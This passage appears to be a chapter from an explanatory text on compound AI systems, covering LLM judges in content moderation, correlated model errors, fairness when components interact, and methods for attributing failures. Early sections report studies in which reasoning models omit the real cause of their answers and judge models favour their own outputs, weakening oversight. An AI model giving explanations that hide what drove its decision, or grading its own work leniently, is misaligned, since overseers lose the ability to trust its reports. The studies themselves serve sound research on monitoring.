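A judge model's verdict becomes an action when software carries it out or a person approves it. X's reply scorer comes close to acting as such a judge. It grades replies from zero to three, and a zero triggers the label that can limit a reply's reach. When X stores the model's reasoning with the grade, it keeps only the last 500 characters, so a user who asked for the reason might not get the part that identifies the problem.

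Even a complete explanation can be misleading, because a model can give a plausible reason that didn't drive its decision. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now old and the test didn't involve moderation, but a model judging posts could similarly remove one because of the writer's dialect and cite the harassment rule.

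A judge model's explanation can be tested by changing the case and running it again. If the explanation for removing a post is that it contained an insult, taking out the insult should change the verdict, but changing the author's name or dialect should not. Each version needs several runs so that random variation isn't mistaken for the effect of the edit.

### How well language models moderate

The strongest argument for using language models as moderators is that a platform can change how they moderate by editing the written policy. If a weapons ban starts to exempt antique swords, a conventional classifier may need new labels and retraining. With a language model, the platform can add a sentence to the prompt and test it the same afternoon. Written instructions also help with rare violations, for which there may never be enough examples to train a classifier. But the new sentence can affect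 other cases, so the platform should rerun a set of old decisions before adopting the new prompt.

Language models are also cheap. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi and colleagues, 2025), from the brand-safety company Zefr, compared six models with human reviewers on 1,500 videos. The human reviewers scored 0.98 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, and the best model scored 0.91. Human review cost nearly 40 times as much as the cheapest model. Meta's tests suggest that newer models may have narrowed the gap in accuracy.

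The choice of model can matter as much as the wording of the policy. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, gave more than 1.3 million artificial sentences to seven systems, including general language models and dedicated moderation tools. They combined the same phrases with the names of 125 groups to compare how each system treated each group. The systems often gave the same sentence very different hate speech scores, especially when it concerned certain groups. A platform that changes suppliers may therefore change how it moderates even if its written policy stays the same.

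Public evidence is thinner for languages other than English, where Meta's employees say its systems miss the most nuance.

### When one model family does all three jobs

Suppose a model writes an ad containing a phrase that is a slur in one regional dialect. If the model doesn't know the slur, a labeller from the same family will probably miss it, and so may the judge that handles a complaint. The records would show two checks that found nothing wrong, but both had the same gap in their knowledge as the writer. (The next section works out how much protection is lost when checks fail together.)

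Models also tend to favour their own writing, partly because a good model's answers are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separated justified preference from bias by using maths, factual and coding questions with checkable answers. Better models were generally better judges, and much of their preference for their own answers was justified. But models also favoured their own answers when those were wrong. Stronger models gave fewer wrong answers but were more biased towards the ones they gave. Having the judge reason at length before judging reduced the problem. If the same bias applies to advertising, a platform's judge could be too lenient towards ads written with the platform's own tools.

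Using another company's model to check a model's work only partly avoids shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models made similar mistakes even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that judge models give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own.

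A second model family is still worth having because some of its errors will differ. But agreement between two models is weak evidence that both are right, so the platform also needs people to check a random sample that includes cases where the models agree. Catching the slur would take reviewers who speak the dialect.

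## How errors pass from one model to another

Two checks on the same advertisement protect people better when their mistakes are unrelated. Suppose 10,000 bad ads go through two classifiers, each of which would miss 10% of them on its own. The first lets 1,000 through. If the classifiers' mistakes are unrelated, the second misses 10% of those, and 100 bad ads reach the public. If the second tends to miss the same ads as the first and lets half of them through, 500 reach the public.

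The second classifier has the same overall miss rate in both cases, so an ordinary test can't distinguish them. The platform has to collect bad ads that the first classifier missed, run the second one on them, and measure how many it also misses.

### Checks that fail together

If each check misses a share m of bad items, the share that both miss is

m² + φ × m × (1 − m),

where φ is the correlation between their mistakes, 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The 5% in the example corresponds to a φ of 0.44.

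Language models come close to that figure. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one statement follows from another. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. With that correlation, two checks that each miss 10% of cases would both miss 4.5% of them. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, whereas fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were unrelated.

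Kohli uses the formula n / (1 + (n − 1) × φ), where n is the number of models and φ is the correlation, to calculate the equivalent number of independent votes, which is 2.2 for the nine models. Adding models with the same correlation could not raise this number above 1/φ, or about 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. People also disagreed on many of the questions, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible answers. But differences in question difficulty explained less than 15% of the gap between this panel and an independent one.

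Later studies found the same problem, though their numbers differed somewhat. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judge models provided only as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and that varying the model family or prompt style did not remove the shared errors. *SynthAVE* (2026) checked product labels for online shops with 21 combinations of model and prompt, which were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so a platform gains more from adding a second model family than from adding a second prompt. The panel still performed better than each of its members, so extra checks can be worth adding.

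Models sometimes miss the same harmful items because they learned the same policy. *Safety-Flag* found that ShieldGemma, a moderation model whose policy covers four types of harm, missed most of the harmful items in a test with a wider range of harms. A second model trained on the same four types would probably miss them too.

Shared errors can also lead several models to wrongly reject the same person. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each of 20 firms interviews the top quarter of applicants. If the firms' preferences were unrelated, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm picked a language model at random to rank the applicants, about 20% got none. An honest advertiser refused by one platform could likewise be refused by the next.

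### When a better model makes the system worse

Suppose an approval rule refuses ads that a classifier scores above 0.9. Engineers retrain the classifier, and the new version separates good ads from bad ones better but gives lower scores. The share of bad ads scoring above 0.9 falls from 80% to 60%, so the rule approves 4,000 of every 10,000 bad ads instead of 2,000.

If a new classifier gives ads lower scores than the old one did, fewer dishonest advertisers will score above the approval rule's threshold of 0.9. The engineers' tests could miss this if they measured only how well the scores sort ads. Lowering the threshold would fix the problem, but another team may own the approval rule. That team may first notice fewer complaints, because fewer honest advertisers score above 0.9 too, so the new classifier could look like a success for weeks.

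Sometimes adjusting the later component isn't enough. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, define a "self-defeating improvement" as a change that improves one model but worsens another that uses its output, even after engineers retrain the second model. They split the second model's avoidable error into three parts:

L − L\* = (L₁ − L\*) + (L₂ − L₁) + (L − L₂).

Here L is the second model's actual error rate, and L\* is the lowest rate any model could achieve from the original data. L₁ is the lowest rate possible using the first model's output, and L₂ is the lowest rate possible for the kind of second model the engineers chose.

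The first part grows when the new output lacks something the second model needs. For example, an image model might get better at telling cats from dogs by representing all dogs alike, which would leave the second model unable to identify breeds. The second part grows when the output is more accurate but harder to use, for instance because the second model can only separate two classes with a straight line, and a straight line no longer works. The third part grows when the second model needs more training examples than it has.

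When two models feed a third, their errors can also cancel out. Suppose an ad ranker multiplies the probability of a click by the probability of a purchase after a click. If the true values are 0.02 and 0.10, the product should be 0.002. A click model that predicts 0.04 and a purchase model that predicts 0.05 are both wrong by a factor of two, but their product is right. Correcting only the click model halves the product to 0.001. Wu and colleagues mention that linked errors could arise between click and purchase models, since a purchase can only follow a click.

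One experiment used a system for self-driving cars. One model estimated distances from pairs of camera images, and other models used its output to detect cars and pedestrians. A new version of the distance model reduced the error from 1.28 to 1.21. After retraining, one car detector's average precision fell from 39.9 to 38.8, and one pedestrian detector's fell from 34.4 to 27.6. A second pedestrian detector's average precision barely changed.

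Car and pedestrian detection declined for different reasons. The new distance model was better at close range but worse farther away, where most of the cars were. The pedestrian test covered only people within 20 metres, so the pedestrian detector should have improved, but its training data included distant pedestrians, whose shapes had become noisier. When Wu and colleagues trained the detector only on nearby pedestrians, switching to the new distance model raised its score from 30.5 to 34.2. The drop for cars was small and these results come from one system, but the pedestrian result shows that the loss can come from how the second model is trained.

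*Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) describes an earlier case from an image-captioning system. The object detector mistakenly found a computer in a picture of a teddy bear. When researchers corrected the detector's output, the new caption included a person who wasn't there either. The picture contained glasses, and the language model probably rated a person as more likely than a teddy bear to be wearing them.

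Wu and colleagues suggest calibrating a model's output before passing it on. A score of 0.9 would then mean the same thing before and after retraining, although the share of bad ads above it could still change. A platform can detect that change by running the old and new classifiers on the same recent ads and comparing the final decisions as well as the scores.

### Failures at the boundary

A system can also fail when nobody has changed a model. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes a system in which a retriever found stored documents and a generative model used them to answer questions. The system ran for 11 days before anyone noticed that its answer quality, measured by F1, had dropped from 0.82 to 0.59.

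A rebuild of the document index changed how the system scaled its embeddings. This shifted the similarity scores, so 40% of the documents that the retriever returned were irrelevant, and the generative model wrote confident answers from them. Every component passed its health checks because the checks covered only speed, error rates and whether the component was running.

The cycling example from the section on feeds shows how scaling can change a ranking. The bridge post scored 0.74 for the stranger and the film star post scored 0.23. If a rebuild multiplied the film star post's numbers by four, its score would rise to 0.92 and it would rank above the bridge post. The search would still run as fast as before and return the usual number of posts.

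In another of Paul and Nandy's cases, a scheduled job began using a new embedding model for documents while the old one still handled questions. The average similarity score fell from 0.78 to 0.41, and the problem lasted nine days, until a user complained. About half of the 150 incidents they studied were silent failures like this. These took 4.2 days to detect on average, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. The true average may be longer, because the sample couldn't include incidents that nobody noticed. Most of the incidents came from open-source projects for building chatbots and agents, so the proportions may differ on a large social network.

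One remedy is to check what passes between components. In a test system, Paul and Nandy required the average similarity of retrieved documents to be above 0.62, and also compared each answer with its documents. These checks caught 73% of the silent failures the researchers introduced. The similarity check would have caught the nine-day case, where the average was 0.41.

An ad platform could track the share of ads that its classifier scores above 0.9 each day. A sudden fall after a new classifier goes live would be a warning. Rerunning the old classifier on the new ads would then show whether the ads had changed or the new classifier was scoring them differently.

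### Filters, prompts and settings

Different teams or companies often control the instructions, filters and stored data around a model. Neumann and Singh use the term "flow-on effects" for the ways these parts change what other components receive or do (*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, IASEAI conference, 2026).

In one invented example, an employee tells a company's mental health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside classifier then labels the case a crisis, which triggers an intervention plan. The chatbot responds as if this were an emergency, and the employee ends up with a formal report on file. The classifier might have labeled the case differently if it had received only the original message.

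Neumann and Singh argue that audits often miss such effects. An audit of one component usually leaves the others unchanged, while an audit of the whole application may find a bad outcome without showing how it arose. They do not measure how often this happens, but the mechanism is easy to find in ordinary systems.

X's feed, for example, selects 50 posts to fill about 35 places, then removes any that break the rules. If a stricter spam setting removed 20 of the 50, only 30 would remain. Filtering before ranking would avoid this shortage, but the filter would have to check far more posts. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (2026) points out that research on moderation classifiers has mostly tried to improve them and has not studied where in the system they should go.

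### Loops between components

A recommender can reinforce its own choices, and a feedback loop can also run through several components. Suppose a classifier wrongly labels a photographer's posts as low quality, and the system moves them from around third place in people's feeds to around thirtieth. People pay less attention that far down, so the share of viewers who like the posts falls from 2% to 1%. The ranker learns from those likes and predicts less interest in the photographer's next posts.

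Correcting the label ends the demotion but leaves the ranker's lower prediction in place. Using rates instead of totals doesn't solve this, because the rate has fallen too. The platform needs to record which posts it demoted and where they appeared, so it can adjust for the demotion when it trains the ranker. It can also show some of the photographer's new posts higher up to collect fresh evidence.

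Removals can also distort the ranker's training data. Suppose 1,000 scam posts each get the same number of views. Moderators remove 900, which viewers had reported at a rate of 2%. The other 100 are better disguised and have a report rate of 0.1%. The overall rate is 1.81%, but if the platform deletes removed posts from the training data, the ranker learns only from the posts with the 0.1% rate. With X's August weight of −234 for reports, the average penalty for such posts would be 0.23 instead of 4.2, so the ranker would do little to hold back any scam that the classifier missed.

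Ranking can affect moderation in return, because a post that few people see will attract few reports. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) classified 27 of 1,000 random posts on Bluesky, a social network similar to X, as unsafe. Bluesky's moderation service had labelled only six of the 27. With so few unsafe posts in the sample, the true share that gets labelled could be anywhere from about 10% to 40%. According to the study, moderators usually review only posts that users report or the system flags. If a platform treated every unlabelled post as harmless when training its next classifier, the other 21 would teach that classifier to miss similar posts.

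A feedback loop also connects the two stages of a recommendation system. *On component interactions in two-stage recommender systems* (Hron, Krauth and colleagues, 2021) studies systems in which several fast models each nominate an item and a ranker chooses one to show. Even a good ranker can't choose an item that no model nominated. The user's reaction to the chosen item then trains both stages, but there is no record of how the user would have reacted to the items that the ranker rejected.

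Hron and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, two common ways of training the nominating models separately can leave the whole system no better than random choice. In their experiments, the combined systems did much better than the nominating models alone, partly because more nominees give the ranker more chances to find a good item. For example, if one item in ten is good, ten random nominations will include at least one good item about 65% of the time.

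The usual remedy of showing some uncertain items needs coordination when a system has two stages. *Exploration in two-stage recommender systems* (Hron, Krauth and colleagues, 2020) found that a method that is nearly optimal for one model could keep making poor choices indefinitely in a two-stage system. The paper proposed having the stages coordinate which uncertain items to try, which took three extra lines of code.

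Generative models can also form loops when they train on each other's output. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026), a theoretical paper, shows that having people select the training examples can bring a single model closer to human preferences but can move it further away when several models influence one another. A platform whose labeller and judge learn from each other should therefore test both after changing the training data for either.

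### Why fair components can produce unfair results

Suppose an employer and a shop that sells baby goods compete for one advertising place. The employer bids for 80% of qualified people, chosen at random. The shop bids for 90% of new mothers and 10% of everyone else, and always outbids the employer. Each has a reasonable way of choosing whom to reach, but their chances of seeing the job ad are very different:

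new mothers: (1 − 0.9) × 0.8 = 0.08

other qualified people: (1 − 0.1) × 0.8 = 0.72.

*Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) proved a general version of this result. It calls a system fair if people who are similar for the purpose at hand have similar chances of each outcome. For almost any two purposes, one can build two systems that are each fair alone but unfair when they compete, whatever rule decides the winner. The theorem doesn't mean that every pair of fair systems has this problem.

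An employer who tries to correct the gap may only hide it. If a quarter of qualified women are new mothers, women see the job ad 56% of the time and men 72%. If the employer then bids for every qualified woman, women see the ad 70% of the time, and an audit that compares men with women will show almost no gap. But new mothers still see the ad only 10% of the time.

Dwork and Ilvento suggest drawing lots, before either advertiser bids, to decide which one may use the ad slot. With equal odds, every qualified person has a 40% chance of seeing the job ad. But the slot is empty more often. For qualified people who aren't new mothers, the chance that it shows either ad falls from 82% to 45%. A platform that fills the gap with other ads could bring the problem back.

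Two groups with equal average acceptance rates for one decision can also end up with unequal rates when a system makes two. Suppose an approval engine accepts 75% of honest ads from each group. In group A, half the advertisers are always accepted and the others have a 50% chance, while everyone in group B has a 75% chance. If each advertiser can try twice and the decisions are independent, 87.5% of group A and 93.75% of group B will be accepted at least once. If an ad has to pass both times, the figures are 62.5% and 56.25%, so group A does better. Dwork and Ilvento, who give the calculation for acceptance at least once, regard this kind of gap as partly a technicality, because a second try brings individual advertisers' chances closer together.

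The same thing can happen inside a ranker. *Practical Compositional Fairness* (Wang, Thain and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of a ranker that orders four books by the chance of a click multiplied by the expected rating.

| Author | Chance of a click | Expected rating | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-white | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Non-white | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| White | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| White | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |

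Ranking by either score alone puts one book from each group in the top two. Ranking by the product of the two scores puts both books by white authors first, because multiplication favours books with two middling scores over books with one high score and one low score.

Real systems can do better than these worst cases. Wang and colleagues, who worked at Google, tested a production recommender with three components. They measured how often it ranked an item that a user clicked above one that the user didn't, and found a gap of 15.5 percentage points between two groups of items. In a simulation, correcting one component at a time left gaps of 7 to 13 points, while correcting all three reduced the gap to about 2. Retraining all the real components gave a similar result. The components' scores tended to rise and fall together, which made the corrections more likely to work in combination.

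Correcting the bias in one component can make the overall result worse if another component has the opposite bias, since the two may have been cancelling out. But it isn't always necessary to correct every component. *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reduced bias in a system that writes answers from retrieved documents by changing only the component that reorders the documents. That component can still work only with the documents the retriever passes on.

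## Finding which component caused an error

An investigator can use a component swap to test whether a component caused an error: replace its output with the correct one, rerun everything after it, and see whether the outcome changes. For example, a classifier gives a scam ad a score of 0.20 when the correct score is 0.97, and the approval engine refuses ads that score 0.95 or more. With the correct score, the engine refuses the ad, so the classifier's mistake caused the wrongful approval.

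Swapping one component at a time can mislead when a case contains two faults. If either fault alone is enough to let a prohibited ad through, correcting only one changes nothing, and neither component appears to be at fault. If the ad gets through only because two checks both missed it, correcting either check stops the ad, and each appears fully responsible.

### Dividing the blame for one scam ad

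In a hypothetical case, a scam ad got 100,000 views. The classifier gave it a score of 0.70 when it should have scored 0.93. The approval rule rejected only ads scoring 0.95 or higher, when the threshold should have been 0.90. The ranker overestimated how many people would respond to the ad, so it won many auctions it should have lost.

Correcting the classifier alone prevents no views, because the corrected score of 0.93 is still below the refusal line of 0.95. Lowering the refusal line alone also prevents none, because the score is still 0.70. Making both corrections blocks the ad and prevents all 100,000 views. Correcting the ranker prevents 60,000, either alone or with one of the other two corrections. Testing one correction at a time would therefore attribute 60,000 views to the ranker and leave the other 40,000 unexplained.

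The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the participants, accounts for all 100,000. It goes through every order in which somebody could correct the components and averages what each correction adds:

φᵢ = average over all orders of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

Here S is the set of components corrected before component i, and v(S) is the number of views that correcting the components in S prevents. Three components can be corrected in six orders.

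| Order of correction | Added by classifier | Added by approval rule | Added by ranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, rule, ranker | 0 | 100,000 | 0 |
| Classifier, ranker, rule | 0 | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| Rule, classifier, ranker | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Rule, ranker, classifier | 40,000 | 0 | 60,000 |
| Ranker, classifier, rule | 0 | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| Ranker, rule, classifier | 40,000 | 0 | 60,000 |
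| Average | 30,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 |

The classifier's share of 30,000 is how many views correcting it prevents on average when the components are corrected in random order. It doesn't predict the effect of a particular repair. If engineers fixed only the classifier, a similar ad would still get 100,000 views.

The shares also depend on how the investigator divides the system into components. If one team owns both the classifier and the approval rule, the investigator might count them as one component. That component would get 70,000 and the ranker 30,000, a quarter less than the ranker would get in the same case if the classifier and approval rule were counted separately.

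The shares also don't settle who is responsible. They are calculated the same way for an unintentional misprediction as for a refusal threshold that a manager set too high to protect revenue. The calculation leaves out whether the classifier's engineers knew that its scores ran low and asked for a lower threshold, who had the authority to fix a fault, and how much the fix would have cost.

Three components have eight possible combinations of corrections, but ten have 1,024, so investigators would usually estimate Shapley values from a random sample of the orders in which components can be corrected. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes Causal Agent Replay, which uses Shapley values to find language-model actions that duplicate or depend on each other. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp,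 2026) reports that the method's developer has validated it only on two artificial models of cause and effect.

### Correcting a captioning system by hand

A component swap needs a correct output to substitute, and for many components a person is the easiest source. Earlier researchers had replaced parts of vision systems with people to find the weakest part. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2017), Nushi, Kamar and colleagues instead had people correct each component's output to find which improvements would help the whole system most.

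The study used the image-captioning system that wrongly described a person next to a teddy bear. The system's detector lists words for what is in a picture. A language model writes 500 captions from those words without access to the picture, and a reranker picks the caption that fits the picture best. For 1,000 pictures, paid online workers corrected each component's output, the system ran its remaining steps on the corrected version, and workers rated the final captions.

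| Component corrected | Satisfactory captions | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – |
| Detector | 68.0% | 18% |
| Language model | 59.3% | 3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 27% |
| All three | 86.9% | 50% |

The system's designers had expected the detector to matter most. All the corrections and ratings cost $1,850, which is little compared with the cost of spending months on the wrong component. However, the workers' corrections simulate nearly perfect components, so the gains show how much improvement is possible, and engineers may achieve much less.

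Workers chose from the reranker's ten best captions, but for 19.2% of the pictures most workers found no good caption on the list. Correcting the reranker alone could therefore satisfy people on at most 80.8%. With all three components corrected, the figure was 86.9%, because correcting the other two had put better captions on the list.

An image-captioning system studied by Nushi and colleagues produced the caption "A blender sitting on top of a cake" for a picture with no blender in it. The detector had listed a blender with a low confidence of 0.57, the language model had used the word in an implausible sentence, and the reranker had picked that sentence despite the doubtful word. Nushi and colleagues call this entanglement, meaning that the components affect each other so closely, or have such unclear divisions of responsibility, that nobody can attribute the mistake to one of them by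 looking at the outputs.

Testing corrections separately and together can reveal entanglement. If correcting either the detector or the language model alone does nothing, but correcting both produces a good caption, the two are entangled in the same way as the classifier and the refusal line in the scam case. Averages can hide entanglement. The three separate gains in the table add up to 27.5 percentage points, close to the 29.1 points from correcting everything, which makes the components look almost independent.

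Nushi and colleagues also found non-monotonic errors, where a better output from one component makes the final result worse. When workers corrected only the detector's words for activities, the share of satisfactory captions fell from 57.8% to 57.1%. That difference is seven pictures in 1,000 and could be chance, but some captions clearly got worse. The language model sometimes failed to fit the corrected words into sensible sentences and wrote captions like "A woman holding an office". Unlike the self-defeating improvements in the previous section, these errors appeared without anyone retraining the later components.

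A component swap can therefore miss a faulty component. If correcting the detector's output doesn't improve a caption, the original output may have been right, or it may have been wrong and the language model still wrote a bad caption from the corrected version.

### Finding the stage without a rerun

Reruns and human corrections take time, so several newer methods look for the faulty component in records of what each one produced.

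The simplest method is to compare each stage's output with an expected output. *FUSE* (Vatsa, Belavadi and colleagues, 2026) does this for an Adobe assistant that finds images and other material for designers. If someone working on a coffee poster types "find beans" and the system searches for black beans, the stage that interprets the request has failed. Searching videos instead of photos is a routing failure, returning nothing is a recall failure, and putting the best match in third place is a ranking failure.

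The team tested seven ways of prompting the model that interprets requests, using 788 queries. Routing success ranged from 72.7% to 84.1%, while ranking quality stayed between 87.9% and 89.0% on a standard measure. Because routing varied more than ranking, anyone choosing a prompt should look at routing first. An overall success rate wouldn't have shown this difference.

These checks can miss failures, though. Recall counts as successful if the search returns anything, even if a search for coffee beans finds only kidney beans. The analysis also excluded queries where the planning model, which runs before the search, had already failed. Because the method doesn't rerun anything, it can't show that a wrong output at one stage changed what the user received.

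Often nobody has written down the expected outputs, so *SETA* (Chowdhury and D'Souza, 2026) tests for consistency instead. It adds fog, snow or blur to a picture and checks whether each component still produces roughly the same output. One of its test systems recognises objects along railway lines, using a detector and five classifiers that read signs and signals. The detector passes if it reports no new objects in the foggy picture and the objects it still finds have the same labels and nearly the same positions.

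SETA then calculates a blame share for each component:

αᵢ = FCᵢ / (sum of FC over all components),

where FCᵢ is how often component i fails its check when the system fails. If the detector fails its check in 80 of 100 system failures and a sign classifier in 40, their shares are two-thirds and one-third. But the sign classifier may have failed only because the detector gave it a badly cropped sign. A component swap would reveal this, whereas the share still assigns a third of the blame to the classifier. Chowdhury and D'Souza acknowledge that the shares measure correlation, which comes close to causation only if the consistency checks are thorough.

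Their published figures are best treated as a rough ordering. For fog, the detector has 0.45 and the two classifiers that ran have 0.30 and 0.10, which add up to 0.85 instead of 1. In a separate test on a group of image classifiers, the method estimated each model's accuracy to within 2 percentage points but picked the wrong one as the worst. (The two weakest differed by only 0.16 points.)

A component can also be consistent but wrong. A moderation classifier that gives every version of a scam ad a score of 0.05 passes the check, even though it misses the scam each time. For a platform, the method would be better at finding components whose outputs change too easily, for example when an ad is slightly reworded, than at explaining why a particular ad got through.

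Language models can also propose causes. *AURA* (Kim, Narain and Nemirovsky, 2026) describes a system at Disney that looks for failures in the recommendations of two streaming services. One model judges viewing sessions as good or bad. Others sort the bad sessions into categories, read the recommender's code and suggest what went wrong. In one run on each service, the first model marked 18,901 of 96,801 sessions as bad on one service and 4,154 of 101,594 on the other.

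The most common type of error on both services was recommending genres the viewer didn't like. For the first service, AURA's explanation was that the ranker gave too much weight to worldwide popularity. An end-to-end run cost $349 on one service and $253 on the other, so a company could afford regular runs.

The explanations did less well when the team tested them. For the genre problem on the second service, AURA proposed two changes to the ranker, both meant to match a viewer's favourite genres with those of each title. Neither improved the ranking on the 1,911 sessions in that category, and overall measures changed by no more than 0.1%. AURA may have misidentified the cause of a real problem, or it may have been right about the cause but proposed changes that were too weak.

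Meanwhile, AURA's score on a quality checklist for that service had risen from 17 out of 25 to 24. One of the two language models that did the scoring also ran parts of AURA, and a diagnosis could earn a point for naming a specific part of the recommender, even if it was the wrong one. Kim and colleagues call AURA's explanations hypotheses and don't claim they establish causes. An early run also produced 904 session identifiers that didn't exist, which the system now removes automatically. A tool like this could suggest which components to swap first, and checking a wrong suggestion would take only an offline test.

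### Where a fairness gap enters

The error being traced can also be a pattern across many cases, such as a classifier wrongly flagging one group's videos more often than another's. In *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, Subasi and Chudziak (2026) looked for such a gap at three stages of MTikGuard, an academic moderation classifier for TikTok videos. TikTok doesn't use this model, and the researchers had to rebuild it because part of its training data was never released.

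The classifier combines video frames with a transcript of the speech and any text on the screen. The auditors ran it on 790 clips, of which 482 were in Vietnamese and 234 in English. For the other 74, software couldn't identify the language.

They first examined the classifier's decisions. It wrongly flagged 2 of 12 harmless clips in the unidentified group (16.7%) and 4 of 46 in the English group (8.7%). With so few clips, this gap of 8 percentage points could easily be due to chance. But the result isn't evidence that the classifier is fair, because a test on this many clips would detect a real gap of that size only about 11% of the time.

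The auditors then looked inside the classifier, where they could use all 790 clips. A simple model could predict a clip's language group from the internal numbers of the part that processes text, scoring 0.71 when chance would give 0.30. They detected no such information in the part that processes video. The result for text is unsurprising, since that part reads both Vietnamese and English, and it doesn't show that the classifier uses the information against any group.

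They also tried removing one input at a time. Blanking out the video eliminated the gap in wrong flags, but only because the classifier started flagging every clip, so the result didn't show that the video was responsible. Removing a component's output is a poor substitute for correcting it, because the rest of the system may break without that output.

The clearest difference between the Vietnamese and English clips was at the input, where the classifier reads only the first 64 word pieces (words or fragments of words) of each clip's text. It read 57.4% of the text of a typical Vietnamese clip and 76.2% of a typical English one. Subasi and Chudziak attribute this gap to how the software splits words, since Vietnamese needs 6.9% more pieces per character. That can explain only part of the gap, because 6.9% more pieces would reduce the English figure to about 71%. The Vietnamese clips probably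 also contained more text, although that difference wasn't statistically significant.

Nobody yet knows whether the limit causes any wrong decisions. Finding out would take another kind of swap, in which someone raises the limit, retrains the classifier and compares the old and new decisions on the same clips. The audit shows why a platform should keep each component's inputs as well as its decisions. An auditor can test the input for every clip, but can find wrongful flags only among harmless clips.

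### Failures in teams of agents

Attribution research has grown fastest for language-model agents, which carry out a task in many steps, such as searching the web and running code. Some systems divide a task among several agents. When the final answer is wrong, the log may contain dozens of messages, and a mistake in one often reappears in later ones.

Much of this work builds on Who&When, a benchmark introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The paper defines a mistake as decisive if correcting it would turn the failure into a success, and counts the earliest decisive mistake as the cause. Three experts read logs from 127 agent systems and labelled 184 failures. This took them 84 hours in total, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

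Language models then tried to reproduce the experts' labels from the logs. The best method for naming the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for finding the exact step only 14.2%. The experts had also worked from the logs, so nobody had confirmed their labels by making the corrections and rerunning the systems.

The definition works poorly when a case contains several faults. *ReCast* (2026) also takes the earliest decisive error as the only root cause, while noting that other steps may contain errors. In the scam ad case, no single correction prevents all the views, so none of the three components would count as the cause. If the investigator defined failure as more than 50,000 views, the ranker would be the only cause. *Tracing the Cascade* (2026) allows a set of steps to be the root cause, but only if correcting the set and rerunning gives the right answer. This method could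 identify the classifier and the refusal line as a joint cause, but it wouldn't divide the blame between them.

Experts also disagree about causes. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked the faulty steps in 289 failures for a benchmark called MP-Bench. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. One reason is that there can be several good ways to do a task. An expert who thinks the agents should have searched the web first will find a different mistake from one who accepts their choice to start by writing code.

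Some of the disagreement may be oversight, since a single expert can miss a step in a long log. But if even a third of these differences are reasonable, a benchmark with one right answer will mark good diagnoses as wrong. On MP-Bench, models ranked steps by how likely they were to be faulty, and the target order was based on how much the experts agreed about each step. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 out of 1 on systems designed by hand and 0.79 on automatically generated ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random ranking. The MP-Bench paper attributes the earlier poor results to assuming that each failure has a single cause. But the models it tested were also mostly newer, so the benchmark's design may not explain the whole improvement.

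Recent scores depend heavily on whether researchers inserted the errors or the errors arose naturally. Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, trained a simple statistical model that ranks steps by the words and fragments of words they contain. They compared it with ASCon, a neural network built for the same job, and with general language models that had no training on these benchmarks. On Who&When Pro, a benchmark where researchers had inserted an error into each run, RecordRoute found the exact step in 90.9% of 6,257 failures. It did much worse on two sets of failures that had arisen naturally. The table shows how often each method found the exact step. Scores for inserted errors are averages over eight types of agent system.

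| Method | Inserted errors (Who&When Pro) | Natural failures (TraceElephant) | Natural failures (CatchBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RecordRoute | 88.5% | 27.1% | 37.5% |
| ASCon | 77.1% | 18.8% | 34.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 62.3% | 23.9% | 18.3% |
| Random guess | 31.1% | 8.7% | 11.9% |

Accuracy drops partly because there are more steps to choose from, about 27 per run on TraceElephant compared with 6 for the inserted errors. RecordRoute also had far fewer natural failures to learn from. It is roughly three times as accurate as guessing on all three benchmarks, but on these results it would still name the wrong step in most real failures. It may be most useful for narrowing the search, since its top three choices included the labelled step in 78% of the CatchBench failures.

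Accuracy also depends on what the model was trained on. When Duan and colleagues tested it on types of agent system that it hadn't trained on, its accuracy on inserted errors fell to 49.0%, slightly below the 49.4% it would have scored by always choosing the last step. A company that buys such a tool should therefore first test it on the company's own past failures.

### What attribution requires

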